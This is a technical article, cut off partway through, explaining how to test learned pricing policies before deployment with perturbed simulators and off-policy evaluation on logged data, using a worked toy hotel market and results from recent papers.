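# Testing learned policies with perturbed simulators and with off-policy evaluation on logged data

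## The deployment decision and the two tests

A hotel that has trained a pricing algorithm on its booking records must decide whether to let it set real prices. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes in what the hotel observes (rooms left, days until arrival, a competitor's price) and returns an action, here a price. The hotel can test the policy in two ways before using it to charge guests. It can run the policy in a simulator, a program that generates customers' responses, and repeat the run with the program's parameters shifted up and down, so that, for example, demand is weaker or customers react more strongly to the competitor. It can also use its historical records to estimate what the policy would have earned in the period they cover. This second method is called off-policy evaluation (OPE) because the records come from a different policy than the one being tested.

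Owners test a policy before deploying it because live mistakes cost money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that on Meta's advertising platform, even a slightly poor automated bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. A hotel loses money more slowly, but with few bookings a night, it may need weeks to tell whether poor results come from the policy or just a bad month.

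A live trial, which is a limited run of the policy in the real market, gives more direct evidence. Rawat describes one at China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about two thousand hotels. The chain could not build a demand simulator it trusted, so in 2015 it let a system learn from real bookings at five hotels in Shanghai. The system set the average discount, and about one time in ten it picked a discount at random, never more than one step away from the best it had found. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% relative to a weighted blend of other hotels in the city, and the chain adopted the system. The trial gave better evidence than any offline test could have, but the chain had to put five hotels' revenue at risk to get it.

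*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) lists four things an owner can do with a candidate policy: launch it, test it online, hold it until the evidence improves, or redesign it. Much of the argument about simulators and off-policy evaluation is about which of these four a good offline result justifies.

### Policies, rewards and values

A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of taking action a after observing x. Many pricing policies put all the probability on a single price. Others randomize a little, which matters a lot for off-policy evaluation because records of only one price contain little information about any other.

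A reward is the number that scores one decision. For a hotel, it might be the revenue from one arriving customer, net of later cancellations. The choice takes some care. A pricing project at Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, used revenue per unique visitor because, as Rawat explains, changes in raw revenue come mostly from swings in traffic, which would have hidden the effect of the price.

The policy value is the expected total reward. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, write it for a run of T decisions as

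V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹rₜ₋₁], where the last term is the reward of the final decision,

and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The sum is there because decisions affect each other. A room that the hotel sells cheaply today is not there for the guest who would have paid full price tomorrow. If each decision stands alone, the sum shrinks to one expected reward per customer.

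A policy's value, V(π), depends on the environment. It is an expectation over which customers turn up, what they will pay and what competitors charge, so if any of these changes, V(π) changes even though the policy is the same.

A simulator is one such environment. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define it as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which actions have no real consequences. A deployment setting is one whose dynamics the practitioner cannot control. A simulator's user can also go back to an earlier state and try a different action, which is impossible in a market. A real guest who asks for a room on Tuesday evening is quoted one price, and the hotel never finds out how the guest would have responded to another, whereas it can test both prices on a simulated guest.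 Pricing simulators usually use a choice model, a formula for the probability that a customer picks each option, with parameters that the owner has fitted to past data.

The logs record, for each past decision, what the hotel observed, what it charged and what followed. The rule that set those prices (an earlier algorithm, or a revenue manager with a spreadsheet) is the logging policy, and the new rule is the target policy. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that much of the literature calls these the "behavior policy" and "evaluation policy" instead. The paper treats OPE as a first step, before live testing, that lets an owner explore candidate policies without deploying any of them.

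### A market small enough to compute

A toy market makes the rest easier to follow. One customer arrives, sees the hotel's price p and a competitor's price q, and either buys or does not. The log-odds of buying, meaning the logarithm of the probability of buying divided by the probability of not buying, are

a − b·p + c·q, with a = 1, b = 0.04, c = 0.03 and q = 110.

This is the two-option case of the multinomial logit, the standard choice model. The constant a is the demand intercept, which measures how attractive buying is before prices are considered. The coefficient b is the customer's sensitivity to the hotel's own price, and c is the competitor price sensitivity, so more customers choose the hotel when its competitor charges more.

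The two candidate policies are "always 100" and "always 120". At a price of 100, the log-odds are 1 − 4 + 3.3 = 0.3, so the probability of buying is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), about 0.574, and expected revenue per customer is 57.4. At 120, the log-odds fall to −0.5, the probability to 0.378 and expected revenue to 45.3. The higher price brings in 20 more from each buyer, but about a third fewer customers buy.

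The toy market has no limit on rooms and no cancellations, and its policies do not use any observations. Most of the possible problems can still occur in it.

### Three values of the same policy

The hotel's problem involves three different environments, and so three values for one policy:

- V_sim(π; θ) is the policy's value in the simulator when the parameters are θ, which in the toy market means (a, b, c).
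- V_log(π) is its value in the market that produced the logs.
- V_live(π) is its value in the market it will meet after launch.

A simulator sweep computes V_sim(π; θ) for many settings of the simulator's parameters θ. Roboticists do something similar in training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, expresses a policy's expected return as a function of the simulator's parameters and describes methods that maximize the average return over a distribution of them. OPE estimates V_log(π), which nobody has measured directly because a different policy was running when the data were logged. The launch decision depends on V_live(π), which neither method computes.

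For the sweep to be informative about V_live, it has to include a setting of θ that reproduces how real customers will respond to every policy in the comparison. Matching the revenue of one policy is not enough. A simulator with a = −2, b = 0.01 and c as before has log-odds of −2 − 1 + 3.3 = 0.3 for "always 100", so it returns the right revenue, 57.4. For "always 120" it returns 63.0, but the true revenue is 45.3, so it ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A hotel that had charged 100 every night could not distinguish this setting from the true one using its sales data, however much it had.

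Even then, a sweep yields a range of values, and the owner has to know roughly where the live market falls in that range unless the same conclusion holds across all of it.

OPE needs two separate steps to work. The first, from the logs to V_log, requires support and no hidden confounding. Support means that, in each situation, the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy would take there. To see how hidden confounding causes errors, suppose the revenue manager raised prices whenever there was a concert in town, but the logs don't record concerts. High prices then coincide with full nights, so charging 120 looks much safer than it is. An analyst can check support by counting, but hidden confounding is harder to detect because the logs lack the evidence for it. Rawat points out that more varied actions improve coverage but don't remove hidden confounding.

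The second step, from V_log to V_live, requires the market to stay as it was. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that standard estimators give the value a policy would have had in the past, and analysts then use that number as a forecast. This is valid only if the mix of customers and their responses remain constant. In the toy market, if the competitor cuts its price from 110 to 100 after launch, customers' tastes have not changed, but "always 100" now earns 50.0 per customer instead of the 57.4 that a flawless OPE estimate would give.

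The competitor might also make that cut in response to the new policy, which is harder to plan for than a change of season. Shekhar and Howard address this problem in their study of floor prices, the minimum a publisher accepts for an advertising slot. They distinguish between the value on replayed auctions with all bids frozen, the value that OPE can estimate, and the effect of a live launch, in which advertisers adjust their bids and shift budgets between auctions. Their best floor rule raised replayed revenue per slot on offer by 47.7% over a week of 53.3 million auctions, and by 43.9% in a later period that they had not used for tuning. They still recommend an online test rather than a launch. The simpler procedures they compared, such as replay alone or OPE alone, all picked the same rule and would have led to its launch. Their caution seems right to me because the logs contain no evidence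 of how advertisers would respond to a floor they had never faced.

### Shifted parameters and wrong equations

A simulator can differ from the live market in two ways, and a sweep deals with only one of them.

A parametric shift changes the parameter values but not the equations. If a weak season lowers the demand intercept *a* from 1 to 0.5, "always 100" earns 45.0 per customer instead of 57.4. The log-odds formula still holds, so a sweep that includes *a* = 0.5 gives the 45.0 figure. Shen and Jaillet (2026) applied shifts of this kind to a hotel simulator in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, and they explicitly warn that this is neither live deployment nor OPE on logged data.

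Under structural misspecification, no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces the equations that the real environment follows. Suppose the hotel's simulator leaves out the competitor, so that the log-odds are just a′ − b·p. While the competitor's price stays at 110, every prediction is still correct because a′ = 4.3 absorbs the missing term. But suppose the competitor's price varies from day to day. With the hotel at 100, about 71% of customers buy on a day when the competitor charges 130, and about 43% when it charges 90. The simulator predicts the same probability for both days. Changing a′ shifts that probability but cannot make it depend on the competitor's price.

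Pricing theorists commonly study sellers who leave competitors out of their demand models. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) calls these sellers "oblivious". In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), each firm fits a demand curve using only its own prices and sales and treats its competitors' effects as noise.

Robotics has the same problem, except that the simulator models physics instead of customers. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that randomizing parameters often falls short because the physics engine stays fixed, and its assumptions, such as rigid contact, may be false. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) acknowledges that the fitted model in its own experiments contained the true system exactly. It argues that on real robots the main error comes from things like unmodeled friction and latency,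 which fitting masses and lengths can't remove. A wide sweep can therefore falsely reassure the owner, because the simulated markets can all share the same mistake.

### What the owner wants to know

"Is the policy good enough?" can mean several things, and a test may be fine for one and useless for another.

The most demanding version is a forecast of how much the policy will earn, which requires the estimated level of revenue to be right. If a simulator overstates both revenues in the toy market by a fifth, it returns 68.9 and 54.4, and a budget based on either number will be wrong.

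Often the owner only needs to know whether the candidate policy beats the incumbent. If the hotel charges 120 today, moving to 100 is worth 12.1 more per customer. The inflated simulator puts the gain at 14.6, which is too high but leads to the same decision. Errors that affect both policies alike partly cancel. The logs also record what the incumbent actually earned, so for the past market the hotel has to estimate only what the candidate would have earned.

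When there are several candidates, the relevant loss is selection regret, the value given up by deploying the policy that a test ranked first instead of the best candidate. This regret is tiny if the two policies earn almost the same, but choosing the wrong policy in the toy market gives up 12.1 per customer. When there are many candidates, the one with the highest estimate tends to be a policy whose value was overestimated by chance. Partly for this reason, *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (2026) argues that an offline pricing analysis should end in a shortlist for validation rather than a single winner.

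Estimators with the same average accuracy can differ in how bad a policy they let into a live trial. Kiyohara and colleagues construct two OPE estimators that tie on the usual measures, with the same mean squared error, the same rank correlation with the truth and zero selection regret. One underrates some good policies, and the other overrates some bad ones. If an owner sends each estimator's top three policies to a live trial, the estimator that overrates bad policies exposes customers to worse ones.

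The answer to "how bad" also depends on what varies. The lowest value in a simulator sweep is the policy's value in the worst market simulated, if the simulator's equations hold. A lower confidence bound from OPE allows for unlucky sampling of the old market but not for a change in the market. Some harms also don't appear in revenue. Shekhar and Howard rejected any floor rule that lost more than 2% of filled advertising slots, overall or on any single day, regardless of revenue. A hotel owner might care similarly about empty rooms or regular guests, but V(π) will not reflect either unless the owner includes them in the reward.

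## What a perturbed simulator can establish

To run a sweep, the analyst estimates the simulator's parameters from past data and freezes the finished policy so that it cannot adjust to the altered markets. The analyst then multiplies one parameter by each of a list of factors, runs the policy in each altered simulator until the average reward settles, and records that average. The analyst resets each parameter to its fitted value before changing the next. All candidate policies should face the same altered simulators, and preferably the same random arrivals, because otherwise one policy can score higher just because its run had more arrivals.

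Freezing the policy matters because the hotel won't know about the shift in advance. Retraining the policy in every altered simulator would show what the hotel could earn if it did know.

### A sweep of the toy market

In the toy market, a formula gives expected revenue without simulating individual customers. The table multiplies the demand intercept a by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and the competitor price sensitivity c by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. These are the outer limits that Shen and Jaillet chose for demand and competition in their hotel simulator. The competitor's price stays at 110 throughout.

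| Parameter changed | Factor | Revenue per customer, "always 100" | Revenue per customer, "always 120" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 57.4 | 45.3 |
| a | 0.5 | 45.0 | 32.3 |
| a | 0.75 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| a | 1.25 | 63.4 | 52.5 |
| a | 1.5 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| c | 0.7 | 33.4 | 22.1 |
| c | 0.85 | 45.1 | 32.4 |
| c | 1.15 | 68.9 | 59.9 |
| c | 1.3 | 78.4 | 74.4 |

"Always 100" wins in all nine markets, by 4 to 13 per customer. An owner could easily take this as strong evidence for the lower price.

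Suppose the competitor matches whatever the hotel charges, so that q = p. Customers' tastes are unchanged, but the log-odds of buying become 1 − 0.04p + 0.03p = 1 − 0.01p. "Always 100" now earns 50.0 and "always 120" earns 54.0, so their ranking reverses. Raising the price no longer sends many customers to the competitor, because the competitor raises its price too.

The table does not show this. In every row, raising the price from 100 to 120 lowers the log-odds by 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, whatever a and c are. Against a matching competitor, the same increase lowers them by only 0.2, so no values of a and c can reproduce that market. With b = 0.01 and a = −2.3, the fixed-competitor simulator gives exactly the revenues of the matching market at every price. But an analyst who has estimated b at 0.04 has little reason to try 0.01, and using that value would wrongly attribute the effect of the competitor's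 behavior to customers.

Even this workaround fails if the competitor follows price cuts but not increases. It then charges 100 when the hotel charges 100, and 110 when the hotel charges 120. Revenues are 50.0 and 45.3, so the lower price again earns more. The log-odds fall by 0.1 between prices of 100 and 110 and by 0.4 between 110 and 120, and no setting of a, b and c with a fixed competitor can produce these unequal drops.

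Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) summarizes it, policy rules derived from an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy.

### Parameters that the data do not determine

Sweeping a parameter around its fitted value makes sense only if the data determined that value. If the competitor matched the hotel's price throughout the logged period, p and q are equal in every record, and the data contain information about c − b but not about b or c separately. The pair b = 0.04, c = 0.03 then fits the logs exactly as well as b = 0.01, c = 0, no matter how many bookings the hotel has.

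The two settings produce different winners if the competitor stops matching and holds its price at 110. With the first, "always 100" wins by 57.4 to 45.3. With the second, where customers ignore the competitor, "always 120" wins by 54.0 to 50.0. The value of c is therefore an assumption. The sweep can hide this when c = 0, because multiplying 0 by 0.7 or 1.3 still gives 0, so competitor sensitivity would appear irrelevant.

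Shen and Jaillet rule out this situation by requiring that no input to their choice model be an exact combination of the others, since otherwise infinitely many parameter settings would have the same likelihood. An analyst can check this before running a sweep by looking at how often the competitor's price moved when the hotel's did not.

A common defense of models that leave competitors out is that they may already incorporate the effects of competition. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines such models and reports this defense as a conjecture from the revenue management literature. By the same arithmetic, the conjecture is true in the toy market as long as the competitor keeps matching. A model with no competitor, fitted to those logs, gives 1 − 0.01p and the right revenue at every price. It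 goes wrong once the competitor changes its rule, and the hotel's new policy may prompt that change.

### How wrong a forecast can be

The toy market has one decision, but small errors in a simulator can build up over many decisions. The simulation lemma is a standard result that bounds how much they build up.

Call the hotel's situation (rooms left, days until arrival and so on) the state s. For a fixed policy, let r(s) be the expected reward in that state and P(s′ | s) the probability that the next state is s′. Hats mark the simulator's versions. The value of starting in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

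V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P(s′ | s) V̂(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first term is the error in the immediate reward, which is at most some number ε_r. The second is the cost of predicting the wrong next state. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no state is worth more than R/(1 − γ). So if the simulator puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states, this term is at most γεR/(1 − γ). The third term is the same forecasting error one step later. Let D be the largest error in any state. Then D ≤ ε_r + γεR/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

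D ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γεR/(1 − γ)².

The square in the last denominator makes the bound loose over long horizons. Suppose γ = 0.99, so the hotel looks roughly 100 decisions ahead, and the simulator gets rewards exactly right but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 × R/0.0001, or 99R. The largest value any policy could have is 100R, so the guarantee barely narrows the range of possible totals, even with such a small error at each step.

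Some of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 100%. By tracking how much the real and simulated distributions overlap, they derive a bound of about 49.7R for the same numbers. This bound can't be improved, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, one environment stays forever in a state with the maximum reward, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. A simulator in which regular guests never leave, when some actually do, would have this kind of error.

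The bound roughly doubles when the owner uses the simulator to choose a policy, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. Doubling 49.7R gives 99.4R, which is again nearly as large as the error could be. Shen and Jaillet use the lemma to analyze a hotel pricing learner, where it sets an error floor that further training does not remove. They expect the transition term to dominate.

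These are worst cases, and a typical simulator will do much better. But a sweep can't show how much better, because ε measures the distance between the simulator and the market, and a sweep only compares the simulator with altered copies of itself.

### Wrong levels, right ranking

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its errors make its forecasts useless. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, show exactly when this happens, using the equation above without the worst-case bounds.

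Write e(s) for the sum of its first two terms, the total error the simulator makes in one step from state s. The equation then says that the error in a state's value is e(s) plus the discounted error in the next state. Applying this repeatedly gives

V(π) − V̂(π) = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …] = ē(π)/(1 − γ),

where the states are those the policy π visits in the real market, and ē(π) is the average one-step error over those visits, with later visits counting for less. For two policies π and μ, subtraction gives an exact identity:

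(real gap between π and μ) − (simulated gap) = [ē(π) − ē(μ)]/(1 − γ).

Only the difference between the two average errors matters, so an error that is the same at every step cancels. The algebra is elementary, as Ariq and Ahmad say, but it explains why the simulation lemma often makes rankings look less reliable than they are.

This fails in the toy market if the competitor matches prices. With a single decision, ē is the real revenue minus the simulated revenue, which is 50.0 − 57.4 = −7.4 for "always 100" and 54.0 − 45.3 = +8.7 for "always 120". Because these errors have opposite signs, they differ by about 16, more than the simulated gap of 12.1, and the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order. The inflated simulator described earlier had larger errors, overstating revenues by 11.5 and 9.1, but it ranked the policies correctly because its errors had the same sign and mostly canceled.

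Simulator errors tend to cancel when two policies take similar actions in similar states. A hotel comparing prices of 100 and 102 will probably rank them correctly if the simulator is smooth, but little money depends on the choice. Errors cancel less reliably in the comparisons an owner cares most about, where the policies charge very different prices or lead the hotel into different situations, such as when one sells out early and the other holds rooms back.

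Training a policy inside the simulator makes its scores there less reliable, because training favors actions that score well, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong. On a pendulum task, *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports policies that earned high reward in a learned model but close to zero in the true environment. Training can also make a policy worse without the simulator's score showing it, even when that score doesn't rise much. Ariq and Ahmad gave policies for two simulated running and walking tasks 500 more training steps against a frozen learned model. One policy's return in the true environment fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model went from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, the model's scores also fell, but by much less than the true returns.

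*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two environments that differ only in their transition probabilities nearly always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, a reversal that training could find. The result assumes that neither environment gives all policies the same value and that the two do not rank all policies identically. Under those conditions, a reversal exists in any set of policies that includes every small adjustment of some randomized policy, even if the set contains only policies whose values are close to the best. The reversal may be tiny, though, and a shortlist of three fixed policies may contain none.

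The paper also shows when large reversals are impossible. If 1% of the probability is misplaced at each step and the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 decisions, one policy cannot beat another by more than one maximum reward in one environment and lose to it by more than that in the other. A short promotion would fit within this limit, but a hotel that sets a price for every arriving customer over a season is well outside it.

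### A well-fitted simulator can still rank wrongly

A better fit does not necessarily solve the problem. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves this for digital twins, which are simulators fitted to a particular real system to support decisions about it. If no model in the family the analyst is fitting matches the real system, then the model in that family that best predicts the next step ranks some set of policies wrongly under some reward.

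To prove this, we can use the fact that a wrong model gives some event a probability p̂ below its true probability p. Suppose the choice is between a payment of 1 if the event happens and a guaranteed payment between p̂ and p. The gamble is the better option because its expected payment is p, but under the model its expected payment is only p̂, which is less than the guaranteed payment.

A hotel would face the same choice if a tour operator offered it a guaranteed 50 for a room. Charging 120 earns 54.0 on average against a matching competitor, so the hotel should refuse. The fixed-competitor simulator estimates that revenue at 45.3, so an owner who relied on it would accept.

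The theorem shows that a hotel can't conclude that a model ranks its policies correctly just because the model predicts bookings better than any other it tried. It does not show that the hotel's ranking is wrong. The proof depends on choosing the reward and the policies after finding the model's mistake, whereas a hotel starts with its own reward and candidate policies, which may be unaffected by that mistake. The proof also does not depend on the model being the best fit, so it applies to any simulator with a relevant wrong probability.

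Amad and van der Schaar also give an example in which a good fit leads to the wrong choice of policy. An action x changes the state by x − x³, plus noise, and the goal is to raise the state. The data contain actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and the analyst fits a straight line. Actions far from zero influence the fit most, and for them the cubic term outweighs the linear one, so the fitted slope is negative, at about −0.35. The three candidate policies always choose −0.58, 0 and 0.58 respectively. Within that narrower range, larger actions raise the state more, so the simulator ranks the three policies in reverse order. More data from the same range would not correct the ranking, because the fitted slope would stay negative.

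A sweep would not correct the analyst's ranking. Multiplying the slope by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 gives values from about −0.25 to −0.46, and the ranking is backwards at every one. The paper's remedy is to train the simulator partly on policy rankings estimated from the logs, which combines the two tests this report compares.

### What the sweep does show

If the simulator's equations are roughly right, a sweep answers some useful questions cheaply.

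A perturbed simulator shows which parameters most affect a policy's earnings. Over the ranges in the table, "always 100" earns between 45.0 and 69.0 as the intercept varies and between 33.4 and 78.4 as competitor sensitivity, c, varies. A hotel with these results should focus on estimating c, perhaps by looking for days when the competitor's price changed and its own did not.

A perturbed simulator also reveals fragile policies. When c falls to 0.7 of its fitted value, "always 100" loses 42% of its revenue and "always 120" loses 51%. If a policy collapses after a small, plausible shift, its owner should investigate the problem before going further, even if the simulator is only approximately right.

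The most useful output is probably the break-even point. "Always 120" overtakes "always 100" once about 84% of customers would buy at 100. This requires an intercept 2.33 times the fitted value or a competitor sensitivity 1.40 times the fitted value. The owner can ask someone who knows the market whether customers might be 40% more sensitive to the competitor than estimated, which is easier to answer than what c will be next year.

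The table stopped at 1.3, just short of the break-even for c, so the result of nine wins out of nine depended on where the analyst chose to stop. It also depended on changing one parameter at a time. If the intercept rises by 50% and competitor sensitivity by 30% together, "always 100" earns 85.7 and "always 120" earns 87.5. Both changes are within the tested ranges, and neither reverses the order on its own.

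Changing parameters one at a time also misses the combinations that are hardest to rule out from the data. One example is the simulator with a = −2 and b = 0.01, which reproduced the revenue of a hotel that had always charged 100. Changing only a or only b from the fitted values would contradict the sales record, but changing both together can still fit it.

Changing parameters by the same percentages can also give a different verdict when the same model is written differently. Suppose the analyst measures the competitor's price as a difference from 110, so that the log-odds are 4.3 − 0.04p + 0.03(q − 110). The market and every forecast are unchanged, but the intercept is now 4.3 instead of 1. Raising it by 50% is therefore a much bigger change, and "always 120" wins by 100.7 to 92.1. Changing c now has no effect while the competitor charges 110. Ranges based on how much the parameters have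 moved in past seasons, or on the uncertainty in their estimates, avoid most of this problem.

Finally, the sweep does not include probabilities for its scenarios, so winning in all nine does not imply a high chance of winning in the real market. The analyst chose the nine markets, and adding ten more with very strong demand would change the count without changing the real market. Averaging the rows has the same problem, because it treats a halved intercept and an unchanged one as equally likely.

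### Worst cases and wider ranges

A more systematic approach is to look for the worst market in a whole set. Researchers do this with robust Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process is the model used above, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaces those probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫 containing every version that is plausible given the data. The worst-case value of a finished policy is then

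min over P in 𝒫 of V(π; P),

and a robust policy is one that makes this minimum as high as possible. An owner who is testing a finished policy needs only the first calculation.

For the toy market, let 𝒫 contain every combination of a and c within the ranges of the table. Both policies do worst when a and c are both at their lowest values. "Always 100" then earns 23.3 and "always 120" earns 14.4, well below the lowest figures in the table (33.4 and 22.1). If the true market is in 𝒫, these figures are guaranteed minimums, which the one-at-a-time sweep did not provide.

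With two or three parameters, a fine grid finds the worst case well enough, but finding it is hard in general. Grand-Clément shows that, for some uncertainty sets, even evaluating one fixed policy in the worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. The usual solution is to assume rectangularity, which *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines to mean that the uncertainty for each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty for every other pair. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that the standard algorithms for Markov decision processes then work with small changes.

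A choice model uses the same c in every state, so it does not fit this assumption well. Low competitor sensitivity might hurt the hotel when the competitor is expensive, and high sensitivity might hurt it when the competitor is cheap. A rectangular calculation can combine these two worst cases, although no single value of c produces both. The result is still a valid floor, but it may be so low that every policy looks unacceptable.

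Worst-case values are also unreliable for ranking policies. Suppose the hotel distrusts its choice model and allows the probability of buying at each price to be up to 0.08 too high or too low. The resulting set of markets includes the one with the matching competitor. The worst case is 49.4 for "always 100" and 35.7 for "always 120", so the lower price still looks better, although it is the wrong choice in the true market. This happens because each policy is evaluated in its own worst market, while the matching market is a good one for "always 120". To test a ranking, the owner should find the worst value of the difference between the policies within the set. Here that is 49.4 − 54.9 = −5.5, so the order could flip.

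Wider ranges in the sweep help with parametric shifts, and extending c past 1.40 would have made the hotel hesitate in this case too, but for the wrong reason. The ranking flips there because demand is so strong that most customers buy at either price, which has nothing to do with how the competitor sets its price. The hotel might then study customers' tastes when it should study the competitor's past reactions. Ranges can also be too wide, because if the sweep includes enough extreme markets, hardly any ranking holds across all of them and the test stops being useful.

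The ±0.08 set works differently because it widens the predictions, not the parameters. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give this distinction a formal basis. Their decision maker has a set Q of models with some substantive justification but fears that none of them is correct. The value of a decision is

min over all models p of [expected payoff under p + penalty(p)],

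where the penalty is zero for models in Q and increases with distance from Q. Models outside the set therefore count, but less so the more far-fetched they are. If the penalty is infinite everywhere outside Q, the formula reduces to the ordinary worst case over Q. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call someone who decides that way "misspecification neutral", because the decision makes no allowance for all the models being wrong. Widening a parameter range enlarges Q but leaves that attitude as it was. The difficulty in practice is choosing the penalty, since the data say little about how wrong an unknown equation might be.

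An owner who suspects a particular error does better to write that error into the simulator. Shen and Jaillet did this by testing their hotel pricing learners in simulators with different customer equations, including one with two distinct customer segments and another in which the mix of segments changes over time. A hotel worried about its competitor could add a rule that the competitor matches its price, then sweep c again. In the toy market, "always 120" now wins unless c is below about 86% of its fitted value. The decision now depends on competitor sensitivity, which never changed it in the original table, so the hotel knows it has to find out both how its competitor reacts and how much its customers care about the competitor's price.

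## What logged data can establish about a new policy

A hotel's log can include a competitor's reaction to its prices, because the competitor was setting its own prices while the hotel was keeping records. OPE can therefore evaluate a new policy without the equation for the competitor's reaction that a simulator would need, as long as the old policy sometimes charged the new policy's prices.

### Reweighting the log

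Start with a single decision. The hotel observes x, charges a price a and earns a reward R, whose expected value is r(x, a). Write π for the target policy and π₀ for the logging policy. The target policy's value is

V(π) = E[Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a)].

The log contains prices in the proportions of π₀, not π. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

V(π) = E[Σₐ π₀(a | x) · w(x, a) · r(x, a)], with w(x, a) = π(a | x)/π₀(a | x).

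This is the expected value, under the logging policy, of the reward times the weight w. Replacing the expectation with an average over the n logged records gives the importance sampling estimator:

V̂_IS = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/n.

If the old policy charged 100 on one day in twenty and the new one always charges 100, each day with a price of 100 gets a weight of twenty and every other day gets a weight of zero.

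The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

V̂_SN = (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

For "always 100", the self-normalized estimate is the average revenue on the days when the price was 100. It corrects for chance variation in the number of such days. Suppose the price was 100 on 530 of 10,000 days, when 500 were expected, and 265 of those 530 days produced a sale. Importance sampling gives 20 × 265 × 100/10,000 = 53, whereas the self-normalized estimate is 265 × 100/530 = 50. Rawat explains that self-normalizing introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows, and usually lowers the variance.

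### A worked log

Suppose a hotel chain has logged 10,000 independent market-days, from a hundred towns over a hundred days, with one enquiry each. Every morning it set each town's price at random, to 100 with probability 5% and to 120 otherwise. The competitor matches the price, so the true values are 50.0 for "always 100" and 54.0 for "always 120".

The importance sampling estimates equal these values on average, but the estimate for "always 100" is much less precise. For that policy, a record contributes 20 × 100 = 2,000 if the price was 100 and the customer bought, which happens 2.5% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of one record's contribution is 2,000 × √(0.025 × 0.975), or about 312. Dividing by √10,000 gives a standard error of 3.1. For "always 120", which has 19 times as many usable records, the standard error is 0.6.

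The estimated difference is 4 in favor of the higher price, with a standard error of 3.3. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from about −3 to 11, which includes zero, so we can't tell from the log which price is better.

Self-normalizing reduces the standard error of the difference to 2.3, which is still too large. A better estimator won't help much, because Rawat's lower limit on the variance of large-sample estimators that don't assume a correct parametric demand model also corresponds to a standard error of 2.3 here. The chain needs more days at 100. At the current rate of 5%, it would need about 26,000 market-days to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

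Alternatively, it could have split the same 10,000 days equally between the prices. The standard error would have been 1.1, small enough to tell the policies apart. The extra days at 100 would have cost about 18,000 in revenue, roughly 3% of the total.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* shows that splitting the data equally among the actions minimizes the worst-case error when the analyst knows neither the target policy nor the rewards. An unequal split can work better when the target policy chooses among only a few actions. In a simulated catalog of 10,000 items, where the target policy chose among the ten best, 1,000 records concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly. A hotel with fifty possible prices should likewise concentrate its experiments on the prices its candidate policies might choose.

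### Adding a model of the rewards

The direct method fits a model r̂(x, a) of the expected reward and averages its predictions for the target policy's actions:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a).

For a single decision, this amounts to running a simulator on the logged customers, with the same weaknesses. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that analysts usually fit r̂ without knowing the target policy, so the model may be most accurate for prices that the new policy would never set.

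The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

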